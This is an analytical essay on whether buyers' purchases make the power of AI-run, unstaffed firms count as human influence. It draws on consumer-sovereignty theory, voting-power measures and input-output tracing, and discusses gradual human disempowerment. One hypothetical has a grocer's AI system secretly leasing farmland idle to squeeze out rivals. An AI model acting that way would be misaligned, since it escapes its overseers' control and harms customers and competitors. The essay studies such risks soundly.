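# Consumer sovereignty as a basis for counting a firm's power as human influence

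## What consumer sovereignty means and why automated firms put it to the test

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that buyers determine what an economy produces through what they buy and refuse to buy. The name dates from the 1930s, when a group of economists was defending competitive markets against central planning. Those economists did not have to ask whether a firm's power is still human once artificial intelligence (AI) systems have replaced all its workers and managers. If such a firm went on selling to people as before, it would keep its power, meaning its ability to change what happens to people and resources outside it, because it would still set prices, sign contracts, and use land and electricity.

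A firm's power might be credited to the people inside it, its owners, the state that regulates it, or its buyers. An unstaffed firm, one in which no person works or manages, has nobody inside to credit. Its owners and regulators may remain, and they matter, but the question here is whether buyers' purchases are reason enough to count some or all of the firm's power as influence that people exercise. If they are, shoppers would still be steering a society's firms after complete automation; otherwise, strong sales are poor evidence of human control.

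### Smith, Hutt and the sovereign consumer

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", a maxim he thought too obvious to need proof. The passage, reproduced in context in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*, closes his attack on mercantilism, the dominant economic doctrine of his day. Smith held that the producer's interest "ought" to count only so far as it promotes the consumer's, and he complained that mercantilism almost constantly sacrificed the consumer to the producer. He was describing the purpose of production and did not claim that consumers controlled it.

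Later writers came closer to that. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that every buyer helps to set the direction of industry, and he called the market "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made the same comparison in 1922, calling the consumer the lord of production. Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay traces this history in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* (2020). William Harold Hutt, who trained at the London School of Economics and spent most of his career at the University of Cape Town, popularized the term "consumers’ sovereignty". He defined it in 1936 in *Economists and the Public*.

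Hutt called the consumer sovereign when, "in his role of citizen", he has "not delegated to political institutions for ..." a certain power. On this definition, people lose the power through politics, by giving up as voters what they hold as shoppers. The alternative Hutt had in mind was therefore a government that decides by command what gets made, as a planning board does when it allots steel to factories. Consumers hold a power that they "can exercise socially", which for Hutt meant without coercion. Each person's demands limit what others can have, but nobody issues an order. People exercise this power through their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)", so walking past a product counts as much as buying it. In 1940 Hutt restated the idea as a power that free individuals hold over "the custodians of the community's resources", and an unstaffed firm would be one of these custodians.

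An early reviewer, in *The Economic Journal*, admitted he could not understand what Hutt meant by "consumer sovereignty", and the economist Jacob Viner thought "individual" sovereignty would have been a better term. Viner's suggestion was close to the term's origins. Desmarais-Tremblay shows that Hutt adapted John Stuart Mill's idea that the individual is sovereign over himself, and that he borrowed from the socialist Harold Laski, whose lectures he had attended, the idea that the state is not the only seat of sovereignty.

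Hutt was asking who has the power to direct the use of resources, and why anyone should accept that arrangement. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency, and that his main argument for the consumer's rule was that it promotes political and social stability. This makes Hutt a better guide to the present question than most later economists, who tend to treat consumer sovereignty as an assumption about choice.

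Hutt treated full consumer sovereignty as an ideal against which to judge economic systems, however, so his work is not evidence that buyers actually direct production. He criticised earlier liberals for treating competition as a fact of nature, and he wanted a strong state to enforce it against cartels and trade unions. In a passage that DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, Hutt wrote that economists can measure the achievements of production only by how far they are "a response to consumers’ will", which allows for the possibility that production responds poorly.

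Hutt did not always keep to this. He also described employers in a competitive society as the servants of the people, as though the ideal were already in force. Murray Rothbard, an economist who favoured freer markets than Hutt did, criticised this ambiguity in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. Critics had accused Hutt of neglecting producers, and he had replied that a producer who wants something for its own sake, such as a worker who prefers leisure to wages, is at that moment a consumer. By this definition, consumers are always sovereign. Yet Hutt also condemned producers who hold back output to raise prices, saying that they violate the consumer's sovereignty. Rothbard thought these positions were inconsistent. He proposed dropping the ideal and saying instead that each person is sovereign over his own labour and property, and that buyers who dislike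 a monopolist's price are free to boycott him. One can reject that proposal and still accept the objection. If consumers are sovereign by definition, the doctrine cannot distinguish a firm that buyers steer from one that they do not, so only a version that could be false is useful for judging a particular firm.

Two features of Hutt's theory fit an unstaffed firm badly. First, his definition names the state as the consumer's rival, so a firm that disregarded consumers' wishes while they remained free to shop would satisfy its wording, although Hutt's worries about cartels suggest that he would have objected to the result. Second, Hutt thought the arrangement legitimate because the same people both direct and obey. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reprints his line, "As a ‘consumer’, each directs. As a ‘producer’, each obeys". In an unstaffed firm, software carries out the orders,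 and software is not also a consumer. A defender of consumer sovereignty could welcome this, since no idle worker or wilful manager can obstruct what consumers order. But it removes the reason Hutt gave people for accepting the market's discipline.

### Control of production and judgement of welfare

"Consumer sovereignty" refers to two different claims. The production claim is that buyers' choices determine what firms make. The welfare claim is that buyers are the best judges of what is good for them. People who argue that governments should give poor households money rather than goods chosen by officials rely on the welfare claim.

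Either claim can hold without the other. Smokers keep cigarette factories running even if they judge their own good badly, and a person with a rare allergy may know exactly what she needs and find that no firm will make it. Only the production claim matters for deciding whether a firm's power counts as human influence. If people direct a firm, its power is human influence even when their directions are foolish. Judging their own good well does not by itself give them any control over the firm. From here on, "consumer sovereignty" means the production claim unless stated otherwise.

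In his encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty*, the economist Jerome Rothenberg also distinguished consumer sovereignty from freedom of choice. A central authority could use questionnaires to find out what people want and then direct resources to making it. Rothenberg counted this as consumer sovereignty without freedom of choice, because people's wants are satisfied although nobody trades. If the authority instead set its own production goals and let people buy the output at whatever prices would sell all of it, shoppers would choose freely but have no say in those goals.

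The second of these imagined economies is a warning about automated firms. Shelves can be full and shoppers free to choose even when someone else, or some AI system, has decided what goes on the shelves. The questionnaire economy raises a different doubt, about whether people who merely get what they want have any influence at all. The answer depends on the standard of influence one adopts.

### Purchases and labour as sources of human influence

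Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the case for worrying about this now in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They consider the possibility that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work, without a sudden seizure of control. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they argue that existing societies have stayed fairly well aligned in two ways. People act on them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Societies are also aligned implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought. They suggest that the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

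They estimate that US consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The two shares overlap because the first is a share of what the country spends and the second is a share of what it earns. When a household buys a loaf of bread, the price counts towards the first share, and the part that pays the baker's wage also counts towards the second. The figures support the authors' description of the economy as mostly humans producing for other humans.

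The spending figure is about right for recent years. YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* gives 68.18% for September 2025. The share has varied considerably over a longer period, falling from 81.8% in 1932 to 62.7% in 1941, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

The stability of the labour share is more doubtful. Hiring Lab (2026) reported that workers received 54.1% of nonfarm business output in the first quarter of 2026, against 65% in the early 1950s. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* quoted an official estimate of 52.8% for the following quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures leave out farms and government, so they do not directly contradict the 60%, and they do not show that AI caused the decline. Haver Analytics, using an adjusted measure, found a fall from 69% to 61%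 between 2000 and 2022 and judged, on data up to early 2026, that the further decline people expect from AI had not yet happened. The official index has slipped since then. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* shows it at 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026 (2017 = 100), down from 95.3 a year earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes only that firms have so far needed people, so it does not depend on whether the true number is 60 or 53. The 70% does not measure control, because households could do most of a country's spending and still have little say over what firms do to earn that money or what they do with it afterwards.

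Workers can influence a firm by withholding their cooperation. A grocer who wants to sell spoiled meat needs staff to pack it, stack it and sign for it. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a newspaper, and they have reason to object because they eat food too. Staff can also strike, and people can decline to work in a trade they think harmful. Once AI systems do this work, the firm no longer needs cooperation from staff. Owners and the law may still restrain it, but any other restraint has to come from customers' purchases, without the help of staff.

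An unstaffed firm tests consumer sovereignty because it removes the manager, whose influence is hard to tell apart from the customers' in an ordinary firm. When a grocer withdraws a bad product, the manager may have feared for sales or acted on conscience, but the result is the same. This makes it hard to refute an economist who gives customers all the credit. Without a manager, the only human influence left is the customers', apart from any scruples the builders put into the software. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about how strong the customers' influence would be, partly because wages pay for most of what households buy, so the loss of work weakens buyers too.

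Their terms, explicit and implicit, need one adjustment to fit the question. Their core claims list consumer choice as explicit, but their detailed discussion of the economy treats deliberate acts, such as boycotts and buying in line with one's values, as explicit and puts everyday purchases among the implicit preferences that drive most economic activity. This is partly right, since a shopper who picks the cheaper loaf is not trying to influence how the bakery is run. But consumer sovereignty covers both her purchase and the boycotter's choice. The more important distinction here is between influence through buying and influence through work, because an unstaffed firm ends only the second.

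### Three invented firms

Whether people's buying is enough to make a firm's power count as human influence depends on the firm, so this report uses three invented firms as examples throughout. None has human staff. Their human shareholders collect dividends but let AI systems run the business, so that the owners' influence isn't confused with the buyers'.

The first firm is a grocer. AI systems order the stock, set the prices and plan the deliveries, and machines carry the crates. Households spend their own money on food they eat themselves, and there are other grocers in town. If consumer sovereignty holds for any unstaffed firm, it should hold for this one.

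The second is a companion app, in which people talk every day with an AI character. The users pay nothing, so the buyers are the advertisers, who pay for access to them. Rothenberg described the same arrangement in commercial television, where viewers believe they vote for programmes by watching them, but sponsors choose programmes according to who buys their products. Viewers have some influence, but it is less direct than they suppose. Unlike television, the app also converses with the people whose wants should direct it, which makes it harder to dismiss John Kenneth Galbraith's suspicion that producers create the wants they satisfy.

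The third firm owns data centres and rents out their processors to other AI firms, whose software decides how much capacity to order. Some of these customers are also unstaffed. No household has ever bought anything from the supplier. Several transactions later, a person may be paying for a translation or a tax return that its machines helped to produce. But the orders may also pass from one AI firm to another without ever reaching a person, and the supplier's sales ledger would look the same in both cases.

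## When being served by a firm counts as influencing it

The case for crediting an unstaffed firm to its customers rests on competition. In its strongest form it does not depend on who, or what, runs the firm:

1. A firm must sell to survive.
2. Competition removes firms that depart from what buyers want.
3. Whoever runs a surviving firm therefore has little freedom over what it does.
4. Replacing those people with AI therefore changes little, and the firm's power is still the influence of the people who buy from it.

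Adam Smith had a version of the first three steps. In a passage quoted in *The Birth of the Neoliberal Sovereign Consumer*, he wrote that customers keep a workman honest, because "the fear of losing their employment" restrains his frauds. Ludwig von Mises gave the argument its best-known form in 1949, in the Mises Institute's *Human Action*. He wrote that entrepreneurs "are at the helm and steer the ship" but must obey the consumer, who is the captain. A businessman who disregards the orders that reach him through prices makes losses, goes bankrupt and is replaced by someone who serves buyers better. Shops deal with consumers directly, and because they have to buy wherever is cheapest, they pass the orders back to suppliers consumers never meet. Mises called owners and entrepreneurs trustees of the consumers, "revocably appointed by an election daily repeated".

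Mises's version suits an unstaffed firm better than Smith's. Smith's workman behaves well out of fear, which software may not feel. The bankruptcy that Mises relies on closes a badly run firm whatever its managers feel. Suppose AI systems run ten grocery stores, and only those that stock what people buy can pay their electricity bills. After a few years, the surviving stores will stock what people buy, whether or not anyone designed them to.

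Mises exaggerated how tightly consumers constrain a firm. He wrote that entrepreneurs have their hands tied, but he also said that a slight deviation from consumers' orders may only reduce profits, and that it takes a more serious one to cause losses. A firm with comfortable profits can therefore depart from what buyers want and accept lower profits. Mises also allowed one exception, monopoly prices, which he called an infringement of the consumers' sway.

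Present-day defenders often cite products that failed. Carden, in *Consumers (Sovereignly) Control Google*, written after Google's faulty launch of its Gemini AI system in early 2024, argued that Google has less power than people suppose. Microsoft's size did not save its Zune music player, Ford's did not save the Edsel, and Skype lost video calls to Zoom despite a head start of more than ten years. These cases show that buyers have real power to make a product fail, but they are weaker evidence that buyers direct a firm. Microsoft and Ford stayed in business long after the Zune and the Edsel failed, and the people who refused to buy those products did not decide what either company did next with its money.

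A firm also has to choose what to make before anyone can buy it. An essay on Hutt from the Mises Institute describes producers' decisions as "rigidly governed" by consumers' spending, but it also describes resources as following "anticipated consumer preferences", which are producers' forecasts. Mises Wire's *How Consumer Sovereignty and Entrepreneurship Work Together* notes a similar tension in Mises, who treated production as the "driving force" of the economy while calling consumers sovereign. Bad forecasts lose money, so buyers do have a say, but only over the products that reach the shelf. If two new ranges would sell equally well, competition does not determine which one the grocer's AI system orders.

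Anyone judging a particular firm can test these premises. Premise 1 supports human influence only if the money spent on the firm's products ultimately comes from people, so testing it means tracing sales back to human buyers. Testing premises 2 and 3 means measuring how closely the firm's conduct follows purchases and finding out what it can do without losing customers. Premise 2 also assumes that buyers' wants are their own, which may be false if the seller's advertising or software has shaped them. Premise 4 refers to the people who buy, so testing it means asking about people with little money to spend and people who buy nothing from the firm.

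Passing all of these tests would show that a firm's managers lack freedom, but not that its customers have power. Chirat and Lojkine (2024), in *Three views on economic power*, find two separate ideas in mainstream economics. The first, "competitive discipline", is the pressure that everyone in a market puts on everyone else. It explains why a firm in a crowded market cannot set its own price, but it comes from nobody in particular and leaves open who determines what firms produce. The second, consumer sovereignty, is the idea that consumers determine this. Chirat and Lojkine describe it as a one-way power that consumers as a whole hold over producers as a whole, without giving commands.

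Defenders of consumer sovereignty can fairly ask who would take the consumer's place. Chirat and Lojkine recall that the economist Edward Mason put this question to the critics of his day in 1958, writing that if the consumer was a monarch close to extinction, his "successor remains to be found". The critics could at least propose managers as the successor in a staffed firm, but in an unstaffed firm the successor might not be human.

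### Buying compared with voting

Mises took up Fetter's comparison of purchases with votes and thought purchases worked better, because only the majority's votes shape policy in an election, whereas "on the market no vote is cast in vain". Publishers print poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers bake for people on special diets. He admitted that the rich cast more of these votes than the poor, which is a separate problem.

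In *Vote et marché*, the French translation of an article on individual choice in voting and in markets, the American economist James Buchanan (1954) called the slogan "one dollar, one vote" at best partly apt. He agreed with Mises that a purchase cannot lose the way a vote can. A shopper who pays for rye bread gets it no matter how many of her neighbours prefer white, and her money shifts production slightly towards rye. He made an exception for goods that producers cannot supply in small amounts. If a magazine sells too few copies to cover the cost of printing it, the publisher closes it, and the remaining readers are in much the same position as voters on the losing side. Buchanan added that they would not feel like losing voters, because they had received every copy they paid for.

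Another of Buchanan's distinctions is less helpful to Mises. A voter knows she is taking part in a decision for the whole group, while a shopper takes the goods and prices in front of her as given, chooses for herself, and is unaware of any effect she has on where resources go. Buchanan did think that markets make people choose more carefully. In a passage that DBx reproduces, he wrote that responsibility for a market decision is "uniquely concentrated on the chooser", who bears its cost and enjoys its benefit. But the decision she is responsible for is which of two loaves to buy, and she has made no decision about how the bakery should use its ovens.

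### Three standards of influence

Buchanan's shopper affects production without knowing it. Whether that counts as influencing the bakery depends on which of three standards we use. Under the satisfaction standard, people influence a firm to the extent that they get what they want from it. Under the counterfactual control standard, they influence it if it would have acted differently had they wanted something different. Under the authority standard, they influence it only if they can knowingly instruct it or stop it.

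If shoppers at the unstaffed grocer like rye bread and find it on the shelf, that is enough for satisfaction. They also have counterfactual control if the system's orders follow its sales, so that they would have found wheat bread had they preferred it. They have no authority, because a shopper cannot require the system to stock rye, and only the owners or the state can switch it off.

The two stricter standards resemble well-known definitions of power that Chirat and Lojkine quote. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This is close to counterfactual control. The sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the probability that people will obey a command, which is close to authority.

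Mises wrote about consumers in terms of authority, as captains who give orders and bosses who can dismiss people. But the mechanism he described, in which unpopular firms lose money and close, establishes counterfactual control at most. He conceded that the consumers' orders "are not tangible". He also objected to calling a successful manufacturer a "chocolate king", because a king can compel obedience, while a manufacturer's customers are free to leave. The same objection applies to calling consumers captains, since they cannot compel a manufacturer to do anything and can only take their money elsewhere. Murray Rothbard and later economists of Mises's Austrian school disliked the term "consumer sovereignty", according to Mises Daily, partly because they thought it inaccurate.

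A defender might answer that authority in business is never more than the power to stop dealing with someone. Chirat and Lojkine cite a 1972 article in which Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that a firm has any power of command over its workers. They argued that an employer can assign tasks to a worker only in the sense that a shopper can assign them to his grocer, because the employer, like the shopper, can only stop dealing with the other party. If they were right, a customer who can walk away would have as much authority as anyone in business.

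The economist Oliver Hart later rejected this equivalence, arguing that whoever controls a firm's physical assets also gains control over the people who work with them. By his reasoning, owners and customers differ even more when the firm has no staff. An owner who dislikes how the grocer's AI system behaves can replace it and keep the shop, while a customer who walks out takes away only the money she would have spent and leaves the shop, the machines and the system as they were.

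### Success, decisiveness and luck

Satisfaction also has defenders, mainly scholars who study voting rules. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006), in *Success Versus Decisiveness*, argue that voters have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about whether their own vote was decisive. That is a good reason to judge a voting rule, or an economy, by how well it serves people, but it doesn't show that those people are running it. Kulveit and colleagues' term "alignment" likewise describes how well a system serves people and leaves open who brought that about.

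The political theorist Brian Barry drew the line between the two in 1980, by distinguishing power from luck. Laruelle and colleagues give his equation in a 2004 draft of their article:

success = decisiveness + luck

Success is the probability that a person gets the outcome she voted for. Decisiveness is the probability that she gets that outcome and that changing her vote would have reversed it. Luck is the probability that she gets it even though her vote made no difference.

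One special case gives a simple formula. Suppose that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, as if each tossed a fair coin. Whenever a voter is decisive, she gets her way. Whenever she is not, the others have already fixed the outcome, and her own coin matches it half the time. Her success is therefore her decisiveness plus half of what remains:

success = decisiveness + (1 − decisiveness)/2 = 1/2 + decisiveness/2

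Suppose three people decide by majority. One of them, Ana, is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. She loses only when the other two both vote against her, which happens a quarter of the time. Her decisiveness is 1/2 and her success is 3/4, as the formula requires, and the difference of 1/4 is luck.

A voter with no power still succeeds half the time under these assumptions. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) gives a real case from the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote there under the main voting rule. The other five members had two or four votes each, and a proposal needed twelve. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never make the difference. Yet it would have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 ways the six members could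 vote. Felsenthal and Machover conclude, crediting Barry for the wording, that success combines luck and genuine influence.

Suppose now that the votes are not coin tosses. Ana's two colleagues always agree with each other, and she happens to share their tastes. She gets her way every time, so her success is 1. She never decides anything, because the other two would win without her, so her decisiveness is 0 and all her success is luck. The formula would give her a success of only 1/2. Laruelle and colleagues prove that it holds for every voting rule only when all patterns of votes are equally likely, whereas Barry's equation holds whatever the pattern. Customers are much more like Ana and her colleagues than like people tossing coins. They live in the same town, share habits and see the same advertisements, so we can infer very little about how much any of them decides from the proportion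 who get what they want.

A firm can happen to offer what all its customers want. Suppose the grocer's system stocks square, long-lasting loaves because its machines stack them easily, and the town happens to like such loaves, so every shopper is satisfied. If they had all preferred round loaves, the system would have kept stocking square ones for as long as the grocer could afford it. If satisfaction were the test of influence, these shoppers would count as influencing the grocer. People would also count as influencing a well-meaning AI system that gave them exactly what they wanted but would not have changed course for anyone.

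The same reasoning applies to Rothenberg's questionnaire economy, in which a central authority asks people what they want and then has it made. If different answers would have led to different goods, the people who answered have counterfactual control, even though nobody trades. If the authority had already made its plans and the answers happened to match them, people get what they want only by luck.

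Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also measure human power by what people could bring about. They propose that an AI system should aim to preserve this power, which they define by how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably, and express in bits. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be sure of attaining whichever she picks has log₂ 8, or three bits. Someone with only one attainable goal has log₂ 1, or zero bits, even if that goal is exactly what she wants. The paper is theoretical and does not deal with firms, but on its scale a shopper can be contented without being powerful.

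### Rain and the farm

Counterfactual control has its own difficulty. A farmer drains her low field in a wet spring and irrigates it in a dry one, so she would have acted differently had the rainfall been different. Yet rain does not govern the farm, and nobody would describe the harvest as a use of the rain's power. If a firm responds to its sales figures as the farmer responds to rain, it is hard to see why its response should count as anyone's influence.

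Defenders of consumer sovereignty can reply that purchases, unlike rain, express what people want. A shopper buys rye bread for a purpose, and when the grocer orders more rye because of her purchase, the change serves that purpose.

The reply is sound for this example because the grocer's response helps the shopper. But a response can also depend on what people want and work against them. Suppose the grocer's system detects that parents are in a hurry before school and raises the price of lunch food at that hour. Its prices depend closely on what the parents want, since it would raise the price of something else if they wanted that instead. A rival might force the price back down, but until one does, the system exploits the parents' wants as the farmer exploits rain. Counterfactual control therefore has to include a direction, so that a firm's response counts as its buyers' influence only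 if it moves towards what they want.

The reply also covers less of a firm's conduct than defenders tend to assume, because a purchase expresses only a narrow kind of want. Buchanan pointed out that a man can vote for prohibition and visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. The vote reflects his values, since he is choosing for everyone, and the visit reflects his taste for whisky. In another of Buchanan's examples, a businessman who advertises on a billboard may vote to ban billboards. Nobody could infer either man's vote from his spending. In the same way, buying a loaf shows that the buyer prefers it at that price to the others on the shelf. It reveals almost nothing about whether she wants the grocer to lease the field behind the school, or how much electricity she thinks the grocer should use.

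The rain objection therefore does not refute the claim that buyers have counterfactual control over the things they express preferences about through their purchases, mainly what a firm makes, how good it is and what it costs. An unstaffed firm also has power over other things, and its effects on those can be attributed to buyers only with separate evidence that they too would have been different had buyers wanted something different.

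### Whether millions of buyers can hold power together

A single shopper seems to have very little control over a firm, much as a single voter has little control over an election. One vote decides an election only if all the others split evenly, and Econlib's *Public Choice* explains that the chance of this quickly approaches zero as the number of voters grows. If no single customer can change what a grocer does, one might conclude that its customers have no power that could count as influence.

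The conclusion is too hasty for ordinary quantities. Suppose the grocer orders bread in trays of twenty loaves and adds a tray each time it sells another twenty. Each purchase then has a one in twenty chance of triggering an order for twenty loaves, so buying one loaf leads the grocer, on average, to order one more. This is roughly what Mises meant when he said that no vote on the market is cast in vain. His claim is less convincing for large decisions that a firm makes once, such as whether to close a branch. A single shopper affects that decision only if sales are already very near the level at which the branch would close, and she cannot know whether they are.

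A group may be decisive even when none of its members is. Ana and her two colleagues always agree, so none of them can change the result alone, and each has a decisiveness of 0. But if all three had wanted the opposite, the result would have been the opposite. Felsenthal and Machover warn in general against adding up individual voting power. Under the 1958 rules, France and Germany each had a power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had a power of 0.75. A group's power therefore has to be worked out for the group as a whole, which for a firm's buyers means asking what the firm would have done if buyers in general had wanted something else.

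However, buyers can steer a firm together only through wants that each acts on alone. Buchanan describes competing producers who would all gain if the whole industry cut its output. They might vote for a legal limit, but none has any reason to cut back alone. Shoppers can be in the same position. Suppose every customer of the grocer would pay a few pence more to stop its lorries driving past at night. Each knows that the lorries will run whether or not she shops there, so she keeps buying at the lower price. If the customers had enjoyed the noise, they would have bought the same food and the lorries would still have run. However many customers there are, they have no counterfactual control over the lorries unless somebody organises them to act together.

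Buyers also don't intend the overall result. A thousand people may buy rye bread because they like it, without any of them meaning to make the grocer drop its contract with a wheat bakery. But influence doesn't seem to require that intent. Chirat and Lojkine give the example of a government that borrows on financial markets and chooses its policies to please investors, although no investor has told it what to do. Each investor may be thinking only of her own return, but few people would deny that investors influence that government.

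The missing intention does affect responsibility. In a 2005 passage that DBx reproduces, Buchanan complained that when people choose by voting, "no identified individual is responsible for whatever emerges". He meant this as a point in favour of markets, where each buyer answers for her own choice. But his complaint also applies to a firm's overall pattern of activity, which none of its buyers chose. Millions of buyers can hold power together without any of them being answerable for how the firm uses it.

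### The standard for judging a firm

Counterfactual control, with these amendments, is the best of the three standards for deciding whether to credit a firm's power to its buyers. Under this standard, buyers influence a firm's conduct to the extent that, if they had collectively wanted something different, the firm would have changed its conduct in the way they wanted. This makes influence a matter of degree, so an assessor can credit buyers with a firm's choice of products but with little else that it does.

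Satisfaction is too generous a standard because it counts luck as influence. Authority is too strict to be useful here, because shoppers have no authority even over an ordinary supermarket with a thousand employees, and every firm would fail before anyone looked at the evidence. A critic may reply that consumer sovereignty deserves to fail in this way. The weaker standard, which a firm meets if it would have acted differently had its buyers wanted something else, does favour defenders of consumer sovereignty. But it is still informative when a firm fails that standard, because buyers certainly cannot instruct a firm that would have acted the same whatever they wanted.

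A firm can pass the test even if its customers cannot stop it, and the ability to stop it is the main thing lost by giving up authority. Suppose the grocer's AI system starts to lease farmland around the town and leave it idle, so that rival shops cannot find local suppliers. Bread stays cheap and fresh, and the shop still adjusts its range to what people buy. The grocer would do well on counterfactual control over its products, and most customers would never hear about the land. Someone with authority could ask what the leases were for and order the system to end them. Customers could respond only after the rivals had closed and the food had become worse or more expensive, and by then they would have nowhere else to shop.

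## Tracing a firm's sales back to human buyers

People can control a firm through their purchases only if some of its money comes from people. The unstaffed grocer's sales records are enough to establish this. The data-centre supplier sells only to other AI firms, and its accounts do not show who those firms' customers are. Anyone judging the supplier has to trace its sales from customer to customer until they reach a buyer who is not buying to produce something else.

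### Households, firms, advertisers, governments and agents

If a firm sells flour to a bakery, the sale has to be traced further, to whoever buys the bread. The tracing ends when the buyer is a family that eats it.

Advertisers are firms too, so their revenue also has to be traced back to human buyers, who may not be the app's users. Suppose a shoe company pays the companion app for access to its users. The shoe company gets its money from people who buy shoes, some of whom may never have opened the app. A lonely user who talks to the app every evening but buys none of the advertised products puts no money into it.

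Large firms often have several kinds of paying customer. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), which draws on figures from Enders Analysis, puts Amazon's sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $68.5 billion from its online stores, $46.5 billion from services to outside sellers and $20 billion from advertising. Of these, only the online store sales are paid for directly by shoppers. Sellers and advertisers pay the other two amounts out of what they earn, or hope to earn, from shoppers.

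When a city rents processors for its tax office, it spends taxpayers' money, and voters can replace the councillors who approved the contract. This is human influence, but people exercise it as voters, so it cannot support a claim about consumers' influence. Government purchases therefore need to be counted separately.

An AI system that places an order is usually spending someone else's money. The buyer is whoever owns that money, which may be a household or an unstaffed firm. If it is an unstaffed firm, that firm's own customers have to be traced too. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. Such a system would spend its own money, so its purchases could not be traced back to a person.

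### Following orders through other firms

The trail often runs in circles. Bakeries rent computing, data centres buy cables, and cable makers rent computing too. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, deals with all the circles in one calculation. It starts from the fact that whatever a sector produces goes either to producers, who use it up as an input, or to final demand, meaning purchases for use, investment or government:

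x = Ax + f

Here x lists each sector's total output, and f lists how much of that output goes to final demand. A is a table of recipes. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of sector i's product that sector j uses up in making one unit of its own, so Ax is the total that producers take as inputs. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

The symbol I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and works like the number 1 in ordinary arithmetic. The exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix, and multiplying by it is the matrix counterpart of dividing.

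Take an economy with two sectors, goods and computing, and these recipes:

| | To make one unit of goods | To make one unit of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Goods used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Computing used up | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Households buy 100 units of goods. Investors buy 50 units of computing, in the form of new data-centre capacity. For these recipes, (I − A)⁻¹ has 1.154 and 0.192 in its first row and 0.385 and 1.731 in its second, so after rounding:

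goods = 1.154 × 100 + 0.192 × 50 = 115.4 + 9.6 = 125

computing = 0.385 × 100 + 1.731 × 50 = 38.5 + 86.5 = 125

One can check the household part by following the orders. To deliver 100 units of goods, producers use up 10 units of goods and 20 of computing. Making those inputs takes another 3 units of goods and 10 of computing, which in turn take 1.3 of goods and 4.6 of computing. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total, including the original 100 units, comes to 115.4 units of goods and 38.5 of computing.

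The human-demand share, h, is the part of a sector's output that household purchases account for:

h = (output needed for household purchases) / (total output)

For goods, h is 115.4/125, or 92%. For computing, it is 38.5/125, or 31%, even though the sector sells nothing directly to households. It sells 50 units to investors, 50 to other computing firms and 25 to goods producers. Counting only these direct customers would miss all of the household demand that the sector serves indirectly.

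This h is an illustrative measure, not an official statistic. National statistical offices publish the tables of recipes needed to calculate it, but those tables describe whole sectors, and two firms in one sector can have very different customers. For a single firm, a simpler rule agrees with the matrix. A firm's h is the average of its customers' h, weighted by how much each buys, counting households as 100% and, for now, investors as 0%. A computing firm that sells only to goods producers therefore has an h of 92%, while one that sells only to investors has an h of 0%, although both belong to a sector with an h of 31%.

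The rule does not determine h for two firms that sell only to each other. It requires only that both have the same h, so any value satisfies it. Zero is the sensible choice, because no household buys from either firm.

The method also takes the recipes as fixed, so it describes where output goes now and cannot predict how firms would respond if households bought something else. An h of 31% means that household purchases could be steering at most 31% of a computing firm's activity, not that households make 31% of its decisions.

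### The dispute over investment

Counting investors as 0% is unfair to many of them. A bakery buys a new oven to sell bread, and a data centre built this year may run a translation service that people pay for in five years. Defenders of consumer sovereignty can say that investment is delayed consumption. Adam Smith's maxim that all production is for the sake of consumption fits this view, as does Ludwig von Mises's picture of shops passing consumers' orders back to distant suppliers.

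If every investment counts as future consumption, however, h is 100% for every firm. Murray Rothbard criticized Hutt for the same fault, making consumers sovereign by definition. If no investment counts, a firm that makes only bakery ovens gets an h of zero for its sales of new ovens, which is absurd.

It helps to separate purchases that replace equipment from purchases that expand capacity. An oven that replaces a worn-out one is a cost of baking bread, as flour is, and belongs among the recipes in A. An oven that enlarges the bakery is meant for customers who have not yet appeared, so the assessor needs some evidence that they will. In the example, investors account for 86.5 of the 125 units of computing. If contracts or past sales showed that half of the capacity they ordered would end up serving households, computing's h would rise from 31% to about 65%. Without any evidence, h could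 be anywhere from 31% to 100%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The range matters because only investment could keep a closed circle of AI firms running. With the recipes above, firms cannot sustain one another by trading inputs alone. If nobody makes a final purchase, f is zero and so is x, because each round of orders is smaller than the one before. But if households stop buying and investors keep ordering their 50 units, the economy still produces 9.6 units of goods and 86.5 of computing. All of this output goes toward expansion, so h is zero in both sectors.

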